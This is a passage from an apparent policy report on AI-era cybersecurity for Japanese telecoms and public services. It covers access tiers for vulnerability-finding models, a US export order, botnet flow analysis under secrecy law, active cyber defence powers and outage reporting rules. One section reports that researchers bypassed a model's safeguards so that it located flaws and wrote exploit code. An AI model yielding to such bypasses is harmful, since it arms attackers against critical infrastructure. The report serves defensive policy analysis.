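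Frontier models make these estimates less reliable. People estimate the chance of an attack largely from past attacks, which happened when writing an exploit required scarce experts. If a model can produce an exploit within hours, it is less reassuring that nobody has exploited a flaw so far. The chains of small mistakes that the FBI described also make flaws harder to rank, because a minor flaw may let an attacker move from the gateway to the router. Companies should expect to revise their rankings often and sometimes get them wrong.

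### Who may use the strongest models

Any organisation can use publicly available models to search its own code, and Anthropic says many of these models already find large numbers of flaws. Access to the strongest models for this work is more limited.

Anthropic created Project Glasswing in April to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In return, they were to share what they learned as far as they could. Before the launch, Anthropic had used the model to find flaws that had gone undetected for years. One in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old. Another, in the widely used video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run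 five million times.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, health care and communications among the new sectors, and estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Almost no local authority would qualify if that were the threshold.

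In May, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, as described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), OpenAI vets defenders before giving them the model, which has fewer guardrails, and a person familiar with it considered it roughly equal to Mythos Preview. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also initially limited a later model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners after a request from the US government.

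Anthropic has since moved from a single list of partners to several levels of access. In June it released the same new model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access that security teams could apply for from October. Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds exploit writing and authorised break-in tests. Specialized Access is for authorised tests of critical infrastructure and research into the most dangerous techniques, and existing Glasswing members were due to move to it. Anthropic states on its support page that the tiers now include Mythos 5.2.

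Three telecom operators have publicly confirmed that they joined Glasswing. Verizon's chief executive said in May that Verizon was the only telecom company using Mythos Preview, TahawulTech reports. SK Telecom, in South Korea, announced on 4 June that it had joined, according to Digital Today. BT followed within days. It was the first British company to confirm its membership, according to TelecomDrive's *BT joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to strengthen cyber defences* (2026), and the first European operator on the list, according to TelcoTitans' *BT joins exclusive telco cohort in Anthropic’s frontier AI security project*. All three probably still have access through the October tiers, but they do not appear to have announced which version they use. Other operators may have joined without announcing it.

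Outside the United States, Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview before Japan's government got it in June. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 around September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, which also names NATO as a member of the programme. Neither ENISA nor AISI had the newer Mythos 5.1 at that point, so both were behind American companies.

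### Japan, Singapore and South Korea

Japan sought access to Mythos Preview through diplomacy. Katayama raised the matter with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, at a meeting in May, and he told her access would take about two weeks. On 2 June, in the third week after the meeting, she announced that the government and some financial institutions could use it. Hwang, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI had given Japanese financial institutions access to GPT-5.5 a few days earlier.

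Katayama would not name the institutions and said the government was paying nothing. She argued that finance should come early because banks make so many instant cross-border payments and criminals mostly want money. Many Japanese institutions also run systems on their own premises. This could make access more valuable to them, since a foreign software maker that scans its own products will not find the flaws in a Japanese bank's custom code. The same applies to a telecom company's billing software.

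It remained unclear whether any Japanese telecom company had access to Mythos. Katayama said that Japan had mentioned other critical sectors in the talks, but Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* reports that the government had not disclosed whether companies outside finance could use the model. NTT, KDDI and SoftBank do not appear to have announced that they have access.

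Tan Kiat How told Singapore's parliament on 5 May that the government did not assume it would always get new models early, and that it did not know of any local bank with access to Mythos Preview. Instead of relying on early access, the government worked with partners who had the model. The Online Citizen reports that when the government finds credible evidence of a serious risk to nationally important systems, it advises their owners to patch and strengthen them. This approach still works if a developer refuses access, but it depends on partners noticing flaws that matter to Singapore and being free to share them.

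By the time of South Korea's 29 May plan, its science ministry had analysed 88 published flaws from Glasswing, found that two affected the country and issued a notice about them, Lee reports in Digital Today. This saved many companies from checking the other 86. But Glasswing had found more than 16,000 flaws by then, so the ministry's analysis of published flaws covered only about 0.5% of them.

Under the plan, a vulnerability management centre at the Korea Internet & Security Agency collects reports of flaws and patches and passes them to companies and ministries. Ministries check whether about 1,200 important organisations, including communications companies, large hospitals and private universities, keep track of their equipment and install patches. Smaller companies get an online tool to assess their own security, help with software bills of materials, and support for using high-performance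 AI to look for flaws in their products. The ministry also wanted to join OpenAI's access programme for governments, but was preparing for the possibility of not getting access as well as for getting it. In the longer run, it wanted to build up security AI based on South Korean models.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

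The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. AI Village, a group of security researchers, says in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that it helped write an open letter asking the government to reconsider.

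American defenders got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore it to a set of US organisations. *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Engadget, 2026) cites reports that put the number at about 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Glasswing partners abroad still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the US government.

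The immediate loss to defenders abroad was probably small, because they had had at most three days to build Mythos 5 into their work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) assured customers that all its other models would remain available, which should have included Mythos Preview for partners that had it. No foreign operator appears to have reported leaving a flaw unrepaired or suffering a break-in because of the withdrawal. Everyone also suffered a smaller but lasting loss, because Anthropic's new safeguard against the Amazon method blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

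The order had a larger effect on planning. The Next Web (2026) reports that the EU had to negotiate with the White House to regain access. ENISA had been discussing access with Anthropic since late May, and Techzine describes the export order as an added obstacle in already difficult talks. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* notes that the EU has no comparable model of its own. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, since American users lost the models too. That is a fair point about intent, but a European telecom company would have lost its tool whatever the order's intent.

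Anthropic afterwards promised to let designated US government bodies test important new models before release, but did not promise allied governments the same. The European Commission is now working with ENISA on a plan for regular access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

An operator can reduce the risk more cheaply by making sure it can still find, rank and install patches if it loses access to any one model. An older public model or a second supplier would be good enough for much of this work. An open-weight model run on the operator's own computers is harder to withdraw, but the best ones are Chinese, and some governments would not want them used in a telephone network.

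### Narrow or wide access

The case for narrow access is that attackers and defenders can use the same skill, and each additional user is another possible source of misuse or theft. When Anthropic started Glasswing, it believed no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. Giving the model first to the makers of operating systems, browsers and network equipment also protects many people quickly, because one patch can reach millions of machines.

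But the head start is short. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By November, five months after Mythos 5's release, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that had matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. If a software maker takes almost the full 90 days to patch a flaw, the flaw may remain secret for another 45 days, or about four and a half months in all. Defenders therefore had time for roughly one full round of repairs before attackers could run a similar model without safeguards.

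OpenAI argued for wider access in April. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) quotes its view that "responsible, trusted access" would let defenders move faster than attackers can adapt. Anthropic also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the best tools. Custom software strengthens the case for wider access, because large vendors such as Microsoft will not find the flaws in a system built for one user, such as a Japanese town's tax system.

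Narrow access also gives two private companies a great deal of power over who is well defended. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A national telecom company can afford to lobby, and Japan could send its finance minister, but a regional cable company could do neither.

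Since August, Anthropic has offered a compromise that gives customers Claude Mythos 5's results without letting them instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a security product can run the model in the background and return only a suggested patch or an alert, so the user cannot ask it to write an attack. This suits operators without AI specialists, and they can get it through a supplier they already use. A list of unrepaired flaws is also valuable to an attacker, so the supplier has to be sure that customers scan only code they are responsible for.

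For most operators, this compromise is probably better than direct access. They would learn of more flaws either way, and the company with 860 flaws in its queue does not need another thousand unless it can also repair them faster. Anthropic's offer of $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, announced at the same time, is partly meant to speed up repairs. But the credits pay for use of its models, and the maintainers who asked in May for fewer reports did not have enough people with time to handle them.

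## Detecting and blocking attacks inside telecom networks

An operator with hundreds of unrepaired flaws is safer if attacks never reach it. Most attacks over the internet cross a telecom company's network, and the company can sometimes recognise and stop them on the way. Japanese law limits how closely telecom companies may inspect traffic.

### What a telecom company can see

Attackers usually work through other people's devices, such as badly protected home routers and cameras. They infect these devices and direct them as a group, called a botnet, from a command server. The owner of an infected camera may notice nothing, and each victim of an attack sees only the connections made to its own systems. But the telecom company may see thousands of its customers' devices contacting the same foreign server at regular intervals.

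Telecom companies don't need to read anybody's messages to find the command servers that control infected devices. In flow analysis, they examine records of which addresses connected, when and through which port, much like an itemised phone bill. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) has been testing this method with telecom companies since the 2022 financial year, and its *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2025) reports that the companies found a number of command servers this way. If a company then cuts the connection to such a server, the infected devices stop receiving its commands but remain infected.

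A suspicious pattern is not proof of an attack. Suppose a company's records cover 10 million servers, including 1,000 command servers, and its software catches 95% of the command servers but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others (all invented figures). It would flag 950 command servers and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The company would have to check the flagged servers before blocking any of them.

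Flow analysis is also better at detecting botnets than single break-ins. An AI tool that probes thousands of addresses leaves a visible pattern, but if it attacks a single company from a rented server, its traffic may look like an ordinary visitor's.

### Secrecy of communications

Article 4 of Japan's Telecommunications Business Act forbids anyone to violate the secrecy of communications handled by a telecom company, which covers a message's destination as well as its content. To block a website, an internet provider typically checks every address its customers look up against a list and redirects requests for listed sites to a warning page. 日本時事新聞 reports that officials at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) consider this an infringement because the provider checks every customer's destinations, including those of people who would never visit the blocked site.

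Anyone who violates the secrecy of communications can go to prison for up to two years, or three if they work in telecoms. A company therefore needs one of the following grounds to inspect or block traffic.

| Ground | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Valid agreement from the user; a blanket clause in the contract is generally not enough | Warnings to users about to open a site that spreads malicious software (in 2014) |
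| Another law | A specific legal power | Police wiretaps |
| Legitimate business | A need that arises from running the service | Tracing an attack on the company's own equipment |
| Necessity | An urgent danger | Telling the police about a suicide threat |

According to 日本時事新聞, an MIC study group concluded in 2014 that an emergency measure against a cyberattack can qualify as necessity or self-defence, but that a measure in constant use often lacks the urgency those grounds require and must instead qualify as legitimate business. For example, providers may discard certain address lookups that attackers use to flood a target with traffic.

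Most detection runs constantly, so telecom companies mainly rely on the legitimate business ground to justify it. This ground works well when they defend their own network, but it is less clear what they may do for a customer, such as a hospital whose computers are under attack.

### The study group on sophisticated attacks

MIC announced a study group on this wider role a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to MIC's *Holding of the "Study Group on Measures Against Sophisticated and Complex Cyberattacks"* (2026), the group was due to first meet on 29 May and to report by the end of the year. It asks what telecom companies can do for cybersecurity as owners of the networks that attacks cross, how they should work with others, and what users should do themselves.

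Its nine members include lawyers, security researchers and a representative of a consumer federation. MIC's minutes list five industry bodies as observers: ICT-ISAC and the associations for telecom carriers, internet providers, telecom services and cable television. The NCO also attends. The meetings are closed, and the published summaries do not attribute views to particular companies.

On 12 June the group heard from NTT, NTT Docomo Business, KDDI, SoftBank and the security company LAC. According to MIC's summary, attempts to break into telecom equipment were increasing, and companies wanted to protect their customers but needed to know what they could do in each situation. One participant was already using flow analysis to protect its own equipment. It wanted to use the resulting list of command servers in security services for customers and to share the list with security firms. The summary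 also notes that many people do nothing when companies tell them they have a vulnerable device at home.

Network data might help companies that monitor clients' systems warn those clients earlier, because these companies see little of the wider internet. But according to the summary, it was still unclear which data they could use and whether the benefit would justify the cost.

MIC's interim paper of July mostly agrees with the companies. It argues that as AI advances, defenders increasingly need to find botnets and their command servers before an attack starts. It suggests rules that would let companies share lists of these servers without legal worries, while limiting who may receive the data and how recipients handle it. MIC does not appear to have published the final report yet.

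The group moved faster on residential proxies, home devices that secretly relay other people's traffic. Many are streaming boxes whose sellers promise free television. A fraudulent bank login sent through one appears to come from an ordinary Japanese household. MIC's regular scans for vulnerable devices miss the boxes because they sit behind the home router. On 21 July, MIC and the police announced an alliance against residential proxies in *Promoting Public-Private Collaboration to Counter Cyberattacks That Abuse Household IoT Devices* (2026). The next day, MIC opened a two-week public consultation on the group's draft recommendations.

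### Blocking websites in an emergency

In the autumn, attackers threatened to publish personal data stolen from Japanese companies, and the government began to consider blocking the sites where they did so. Hisayuki Fujii, Hayashi's successor as MIC minister, announced a separate working group on 10 November. It first met ten days later.

MIC officials proposed that telecom companies could sometimes block a site on the ground of necessity, without a new law. The danger would have to be urgent and likely to spread, such as when a site distributes malware and threatens many people's rights or the operation of essential services. The officials wanted companies and the government to agree on the procedure in advance.

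The model is the blocking of child abuse images, which an MIC panel accepted in 2008 on grounds of necessity. A private association has doctors and lawyers assess reported sites, checks that the material is still online and sends internet providers a list of sites to block. It also hears objections from site owners. The working group still has to decide how far the state may be involved, who would judge a site and who would review the decision afterwards.

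An MIC panel on online casinos reached a stricter conclusion in July. It found that providers should not voluntarily block casino sites by relying on a legal interpretation, and that blocking would need a basis in law. It also wanted the government to try less intrusive measures first and to weigh the benefits of blocking against the lost freedom. Stolen data may present a more urgent danger than gambling, which would justify allowing a short block but not a permanent blocklist.

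Methods other than blocking can be quick. After a break-in at the internet company GMO, the attacker apparently published customer-related information on an extortion site on 27 October, and the site's domain was out of service the next day. *総務省、ブロッキング議論へ。通信の秘密が焦点* (2026), an article on the technology site すまほん!!, relays a Kyodo report that MIC had asked telecom companies in late October to make the site inaccessible. Fujii would not confirm this. If suspending a domain takes a day, blocking adds little unless the attacker keeps moving the data to new addresses.

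### What the government may collect

Act No. 42 of 2025, which also introduced the duty to report incidents, gives the government its own power to analyse traffic. The NCO's outline describes a voluntary route and a compulsory one. Under the voluntary route, an operator of essential services can agree to let the government analyse traffic entering its systems from abroad, and receives any findings it needs to protect itself. Either side may ask for talks, and the other may refuse them only for a good reason, but neither has to sign an agreement.

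Without an agreement, the rules depend on where the traffic starts and ends.

| Traffic | May the government collect it? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| From one foreign country to another through Japan | Yes | It suspects that attack traffic is passing through particular equipment, and could hardly investigate the attack otherwise |
| Between Japan and a foreign country | Yes | It suspects particular foreign equipment or data of a role in an attack, and has no practical alternative |
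| Within Japan | No | |

The foreign-to-foreign category could be large, because nearly all traffic across the Pacific changes cables in Japan, according to the outline.

Compulsory collection needs advance approval from a commission. The prime minister appoints its chair and four members with the consent of both houses of parliament. Before anybody sees the data, a computer must filter it, keep only technical information that appears relevant to the attack, such as IP addresses, times and commands to machines, and immediately delete the rest. Email subjects and texts, attachments, phone conversations and the contents of web pages count as communication between people, so the government may not keep them. The same filtering applies to traffic that an operator hands over voluntarily.

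This filtering goes further than the companies' flow analysis. A malicious command can travel in the same part of a data packet as the text of an email, so the filter has to examine that part to tell them apart. The privacy of emails therefore depends on the software and on the commission's inspections of how officials use it. An official who misuses or leaks the data faces up to three years in prison, or up to four for passing on a database.

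These powers take effect on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future.

### Action against an attacking server

Japan's police and military (the Self-Defence Forces) have been allowed to break into servers used in attacks and disable them since 1 October 2026, TV Asahi reports in *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026). Until the government can collect traffic, they have to find those servers through other sources, such as incident reports and information from allies.

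Only specially designated police officers may act, and only in urgent cases where an attack would otherwise threaten serious harm to people or property. They can order the server's administrator to deal with the attack, or log in themselves, perhaps through a vulnerability, and delete the attack software or lock the attacker out. If the server may be abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister.

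Japan's prime minister can send in the Self-Defence Forces against a highly organised attack from abroad on important computers, including those of local authorities. This is allowed only if the forces have skills or information essential to the response, and if the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, requests or agrees to their involvement. The forces then work with the police. They can also protect their own computers and those of American forces in Japan.

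Both need the oversight commission's approval beforehand. If there is no time to get it, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards.

### The privacy objections

Critics of surveillance laws often warn that governments will later widen their powers. Japan's government took steps towards this before it had used its existing power to collect traffic that is not purely domestic. On 6 November Takaichi ordered a study of amendments to the Act. Four days later Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister now responsible for cybersecurity, said the government was about to start considering whether to analyse purely domestic traffic, according to 日本時事新聞.

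Residential proxies are a good argument for the extension, since the last step of such an attack runs from a Japanese home to a Japanese bank. However, the attacker's instructions to the device often come from abroad, and the Act can already cover those. The government would have a better case if it used the existing powers for a while and could then show which attacks it had missed.

日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起* (2026) reports that Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the opposition Democratic Party for the People, worries instead that the system may already be out of date, because attackers can use AI without the limits that bind defenders. He may be right about speed, but faster analysis of foreign traffic does not require access to domestic traffic.

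Oversight has a similar problem with speed. If attacks take minutes, the police may often have no time to ask the commission first, and notifying it afterwards could become the normal procedure instead of the exception. Parliament will be able to notice this, because the commission must report how many requests for approval and how many later notifications it received. Sugiyama (2026), in *Japan's Cyber-Intelligence Overhaul is an Opportunity to Champion the Rule of Law*, sees the reform as a chance for Japan to show its commitment to legal limits.

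Telecom companies may also block legitimate traffic by mistake, which is a more everyday risk. In MIC's summary of the study group's third meeting, one member argues that the companies cannot respond quickly unless customers accept some of this risk in advance or say which services matter most to them. A clause in the small print would probably not be enough under the 2014 view of consent. A security service that customers opt into would fit the law better, but it would not protect those who don't sign up.

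### What network-level action has achieved

MIC's white paper reports some success from its scans for badly protected devices and its warnings to their owners. It does not give figures for how many devices owners repaired, or how many botnets shrank after companies found their command servers. The interim paper mentions that Google disabled a huge network of hijacked phones and television boxes, and that Germany asked internet providers to notify owners of infected devices, but gives no figures for the effect of either.

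Total attack traffic would be a poor measure of success, because 99.4% of what Japanese police observed in 2025 came from foreign addresses. Even a perfect clean-up of Japanese devices would barely have reduced the total, which rose about tenfold between 2015 and 2025, to roughly one packet every 13 seconds for each address that NICT monitors.

Those devices do harm far out of proportion to their share of the traffic. 総務省's *家庭用IoT機器を悪用するレジデンシャルプロキシの対策について（提言）（案）* cites police figures showing that criminals used residential proxies in at least 1,918 of the 4,369 online banking thefts of 2024, or 44%. Victims lost about 2.9 billion yen ($18 million) in those cases. If the police publish the same figure each year, the new alliance will have a baseline, although banks' own security improvements could also lower the number.

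## Keeping telecom and public services running during an attack

Some attacks will get past patches and network filters. MIC's working group on local government security accepted in April 2026 that it is hard to prevent every intrusion. New Zealand's NCSC likewise told government agencies in *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026) that incidents "will occur". Japan's unified standard is based on the same assumption, so operators have to decide in advance how much harm they can tolerate.

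Telecom operators and local authorities usually plan for an attack by setting three targets for each service. The recovery time objective is the longest the service may be down. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the operator can accept losing, measured in time. If a town copies its files at midnight and loses the originals at noon, it loses twelve hours of work. The minimum service level is what the operator must keep delivering until it has restored everything. For example, a town might decide that its resident register can be down for three days and lose one day of entries, provided staff can still issue 20 urgent certificates a day (these figures are invented).

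The minimum service an operator maintains during an attack should depend on what its most important customers need. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the agency responsible for Australia's cyber defence, advises operators to identify the military sites and essential services that depend on them and to set a target in physical units, such as megawatts or gallons of water a day. A telecom company could count the emergency calls and hospital lines it must carry, and give home video lower priority.

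### Isolation and recovery

CISA built its May 2026 CI Fortify guidance around isolation and recovery. Isolation means cutting a vital system's outside connections while keeping the service running. Recovery means rebuilding compromised systems, if necessary while they are still cut off. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes the worst case operators should plan for, in which they cannot trust their telecom, internet and equipment suppliers, and intruders already have a foothold in the networks that run their machinery. According to SecurityWeek, operators should be able to deliver essential services in isolation for weeks or months.

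The NCO pointed to this guidance in its May notice but did not specifically ask Japanese operators to be able to run while cut off from the outside.

Isolation takes a lot of preparation. In July the Australian directorate, CISA and other agencies published a detailed guide to it, according to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026). An operator first lists the smallest set of systems that the service needs, then every connection into them, including office networks, suppliers' remote access and cloud services. Next it builds points where it can cut these connections, and removes hidden dependencies. For example, a control room may fail when somebody disconnects the office network, because its computers use a server there to check passwords or set their clocks.

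The operator can then isolate itself in stages. For an imaginary electricity company, the guide suggests blocking staff logins from home, then from the office, then cutting all links between office and control systems. The company would next cut the less important links to other utilities, and finally everything else. It should decide beforehand what will trigger each stage, and keep a printed copy of the plan. In AISI's December test, the fastest break-in took just over five hours, so staff who noticed such an attack early might have time to work through the stages by hand.

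Isolation also creates risks. Isolated systems miss patches, outside specialists cannot monitor them, and staff have to carry data in on memory sticks that may be infected. Because AI is now finding flaws so quickly, a control system cut off for two months could have many known vulnerabilities by the end of that time. The operator should fix the worst of them before reconnecting the system.

A telecom company cannot cut all its outside connections during an attack, as a water company can, without stopping its own service. The Australian directorate acknowledges that complete isolation may not be feasible for operators with internet-facing services or scattered sites, and a mobile network has both. It advises these operators to strengthen the boundary around vital systems, separate the network that engineers use to control equipment, and be able to rebuild quickly. A phone company under attack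 could then block suppliers and office computers from its control systems while calls continue. It could not block other phone companies so easily, because their networks must exchange signals with its own to connect calls between them.

The guide also tells operators to treat any service they buy from a telecom company as "untrusted and potentially hostile", and to encrypt what they send over it with their own equipment. Encryption protects a power company's commands from an intruder in the phone network, but the commands still won't arrive if the network is down. The network also needs grid electricity once its batteries and generators run out. The power and telecom companies therefore need to work out together how long each can operate without the other.

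Operators also need to prepare for recovery. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's summary, advises them to keep current documentation and backups of important configurations so that they don't have to recreate a network from scratch. It also advises them to practise replacing compromised systems and switching to manual operation, and to look for recovery steps that depend on something that may be unavailable in a crisis. For instance, replacement software may not start until it has contacted its maker's licensing server. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA asked equipment vendors to remove barriers to isolation and recovery, and offered to assess the preparations of operators that take part in the initiative.

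Outside help may also be scarce after a large attack, because many operators will want the same engineers, incident responders and fuel deliveries at once. A small operator that relies on one contractor should find out beforehand how many other customers the contractor has promised priority to.

### What the law requires of telecom companies

Japan's Telecommunications Business Act requires network operators to maintain their equipment to technical standards meant to stop a breakdown from seriously disrupting service. Companies that carry emergency calls must meet additional requirements. British phone providers must ensure the "fullest possible" availability of their services and uninterrupted access to emergency numbers. ISPreview's *Ofcom Warns UK Phone Providers to Ensure Customers Can Contact 999* (2025) reports that Ofcom began checking compliance in November 2025, after fining several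 providers.

A backup can fail together with the system it should replace. In December 2015 a flood disabled a telephone exchange in York, and 74 attempted emergency calls failed to connect. KCOM, the phone company for the Hull area, had backup routes, but they ran through the same exchange, according to Ofcom's *KCOM fined £900,000 for emergency-call failure*. An attacker could exploit the same mistake wherever a main system and its backup share a building, an administrator's password or a software flaw.

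Britain's telecom outage rules apply whether or not an attack caused the outage. The law defines a "security compromise" to include anything that compromises the availability of a network, according to Ofcom's *DRAFT REVISED General statement of policy under section 105Y*, so an outage caused by a flood can count. Providers must report the more serious cases to Ofcom. According to Conventus Law's *UK Revised Telecoms Security Guidance*, reports of urgent cases are due within 3 hours, with a follow-up within 72 hours.

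Japanese telecom companies must report a "serious accident" promptly and send a detailed report within 30 days. The first report helps the communications ministry (MIC) warn the public and other government bodies, and the second helps prevent a repeat. *IP ネットワーク設備委員会 報告* (2025), by a panel of MIC's advisory council on communications (情報通信審議会), compares Japan's reporting thresholds with those abroad. The table shows the main thresholds. The British figure for fixed lines comes from Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

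| Service | Threshold for reporting an outage |
|---|---|
| Japan, voice calls including emergency calls | 1 hour and 30,000 users |
| Japan, other voice calls | 1 hour and 100,000 users, or 2 hours and 30,000 |
| Japan, internet access | 1 hour and 1 million users, or 2 hours and 30,000 |
| Japan, free internet services | 12 hours and 1 million users, or 24 hours and 100,000 |
| Britain, fixed lines | 1 hour and 100,000 customers |
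| European Union | Users × hours of at least 1 million |

British mobile operators have used their own definitions of a major failure, which led to inconsistent reports. CMS's *Ofcom consults on updated telecoms security incident reporting guidance* describes Ofcom's proposal to replace these with common criteria based on the number of customers and cell sites and the length of the outage. Ofcom does not appear to have announced a final decision.

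An outage at Rakuten Mobile in April 2024 shows how much the choice of rule matters. Data service failed in western Japan for 1 hour 27 minutes, or 1.45 hours, and up to 960,000 people lost it:

960,000 users × 1.45 hours = 1,392,000 user-hours

This is above the European threshold of 1 million. The outage did not count as a serious accident in Japan, because it fell 40,000 users short of the one-hour rule and 33 minutes short of the two-hour rule. The European result is less certain, because 960,000 was the maximum number of users affected. If the average over the whole outage was below about 690,000, the total would have been under 1 million.

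Multiplying users by hours can also miss an outage that is serious for one area. In July 2023 an NTT West failure affected internet access across all of Mie prefecture for 1 hour 58 minutes, two minutes short of Japan's two-hour rule. It affected at most 220,000 users, which comes to about 433,000 user-hours, less than half the European threshold.

In August 2025, the council's panel proposed lowering the one-hour threshold for internet access from 1 million users to 100,000, which both outages would have met. It also wanted large messaging and email services to report after two or four hours, depending on the number of users. It is unclear whether MIC has put these changes into force.

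LY Corporation objected that a company which reports a serious accident risks public criticism through ministry guidance, and that a system meant for learning should be separate from blame. The ministry had issued such guidance in only 7 of 42 serious accidents over five years, so the risk is moderate. The panel expected the stricter rule for internet access to add only 3.4 reports a year across the industry.

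Act No. 42 requires designated operators to report an attack on a registered computer even if no customer loses service. The outage thresholds therefore matter most for companies the Act does not cover, and in the first hours of a failure, before anyone knows the cause.

### How far one failure can spread

The worst recent Japanese outage was caused by a wrong setting during maintenance, not an attack. It disrupted KDDI's mobile network for 61 hours and 25 minutes in July 2022. Jiji Press' *KDDI障害、3091万人に影響 過去最大規模、報告書提出* (2022) reports that it affected about 23.16 million users of voice calls and 7.75 million users of data, though some people may be counted in both figures. That makes at most 1.9 billion user-hours, since many customers could still use the network some of the time. This upper limit is more than 1,300 times the Rakuten figure.

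The failure also interrupted weather observations, some bank cash machines, parcel deliveries and internet-connected cars, all of which relied on KDDI's network. User-hours are a poor measure of these effects, because a cash machine that serves hundreds of people counts as one connection, just like a private phone. If an attack had caused the failure, KDDI's engineers would also have had to check that no attacker was still inside the network and ready to undo their repairs.

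### Borrowing another company's network

The outage led Japan's mobile companies to develop a shared fallback. SoftBank's *Japan's Mobile Carriers Launch "JAPAN Roaming," a Nationwide Emergency Roaming Service* (2026) announced that from 1 April 2026, customers of five companies could temporarily use another company's 4G network during a large disaster or outage.

*IPネットワーク設備委員会報告 概要* (情報通信審議会, 2026) describes two modes of the service. In full roaming, customers can make calls, send texts and use data at up to 300 kilobits per second, which is enough for messages and login codes but probably not for much video. This mode works only if the failed company's central subscriber database is still running, because the helping network uses it to check who the customers are. In the second mode, used when the database is down, people can make only emergency calls.

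The emergency-only mode has serious limits. It needs phones that were due to go on sale from spring 2026. The council says people usually replace their phones every four to five years, so many will probably not have one that works with this mode until about 2030. The emergency services cannot call people back. A phone may also show "no service" even when an emergency call would get through, so its owner may never try to call.

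Roaming will not start immediately. When a company's core equipment fails, the companies begin talks on activating roaming if the outage exceeds the serious-accident threshold, looks likely to last and roaming would help. For voice calls, this generally means waiting at least an hour before talks begin. The companies must then complete the rest of an 11-step procedure, which they are trying to shorten. A company that takes on another's customers must also limit the traffic it accepts, because millions of extra phones could overload its network.

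The published criteria cover earthquakes, other disasters and equipment failures, but none are specific to cyberattacks. Deciding whether to provide full roaming is harder during an attack, because the helping company has to keep exchanging data with a network that may contain intruders. It might reasonably prefer to disconnect, which would protect its own customers but leave the other company's customers with emergency calls at best. The companies should agree on how to handle this before an attack.

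People can also use free public Wi-Fi, a second SIM card from another company, or a phone that connects directly to a satellite, all of which MIC's council has encouraged. These backups are especially useful to organisations. For example, a town hall that keeps a few phones on a different network can still reach its fire service when its usual network fails.

### Running a town hall on paper

A continuity plan sets out which services an organisation will keep running in an emergency, how it will do so, and in what order it will restore the rest. Public offices used to work on paper, but many no longer have the card indexes, forms and staff that this required. There seem to be no published Japanese figures for how long each service can last without computers. The table gives a rough idea, based on what staff would have to look up.

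| Service | What staff can do on paper | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation shelters | List arrivals by hand | Comparing lists between shelters after a few days |
| Notices of births, deaths and moves | Accept and date the forms | The backlog when the computers return |
| Residence certificates | Almost nothing without a copy of the register | Stops on the first day unless there is an offline copy |
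| Monthly benefits | Repeat last month's payments, if the bank has the list | More errors with each payment |

The backlog from an outage can last much longer than the outage itself. Suppose a town receives 200 forms a day and its computers are down for ten working days, leaving staff with 2,000 forms to enter. If they can process 250 a day while 200 new ones arrive, they clear only 50 of the backlog a day and need another 40 working days to catch up. Unless the town hires temporary help, the two-week outage causes ten weeks of disruption.

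MIC's guideline on continuity for local authorities' computer departments centres on earthquakes. An earthquake damages equipment in one region, so a copy in another region should survive, and the newest copy is the best one to restore. An attacker who has an administrator's password can delete or encrypt every copy that the network can reach, however far away it is. The newest copy may also contain the attacker's software. If the intruder got in three weeks before anyone noticed, the town may have to restore a copy from before the break-in and re-enter three weeks of changes, even though its plan set a one-day limit on lost data.

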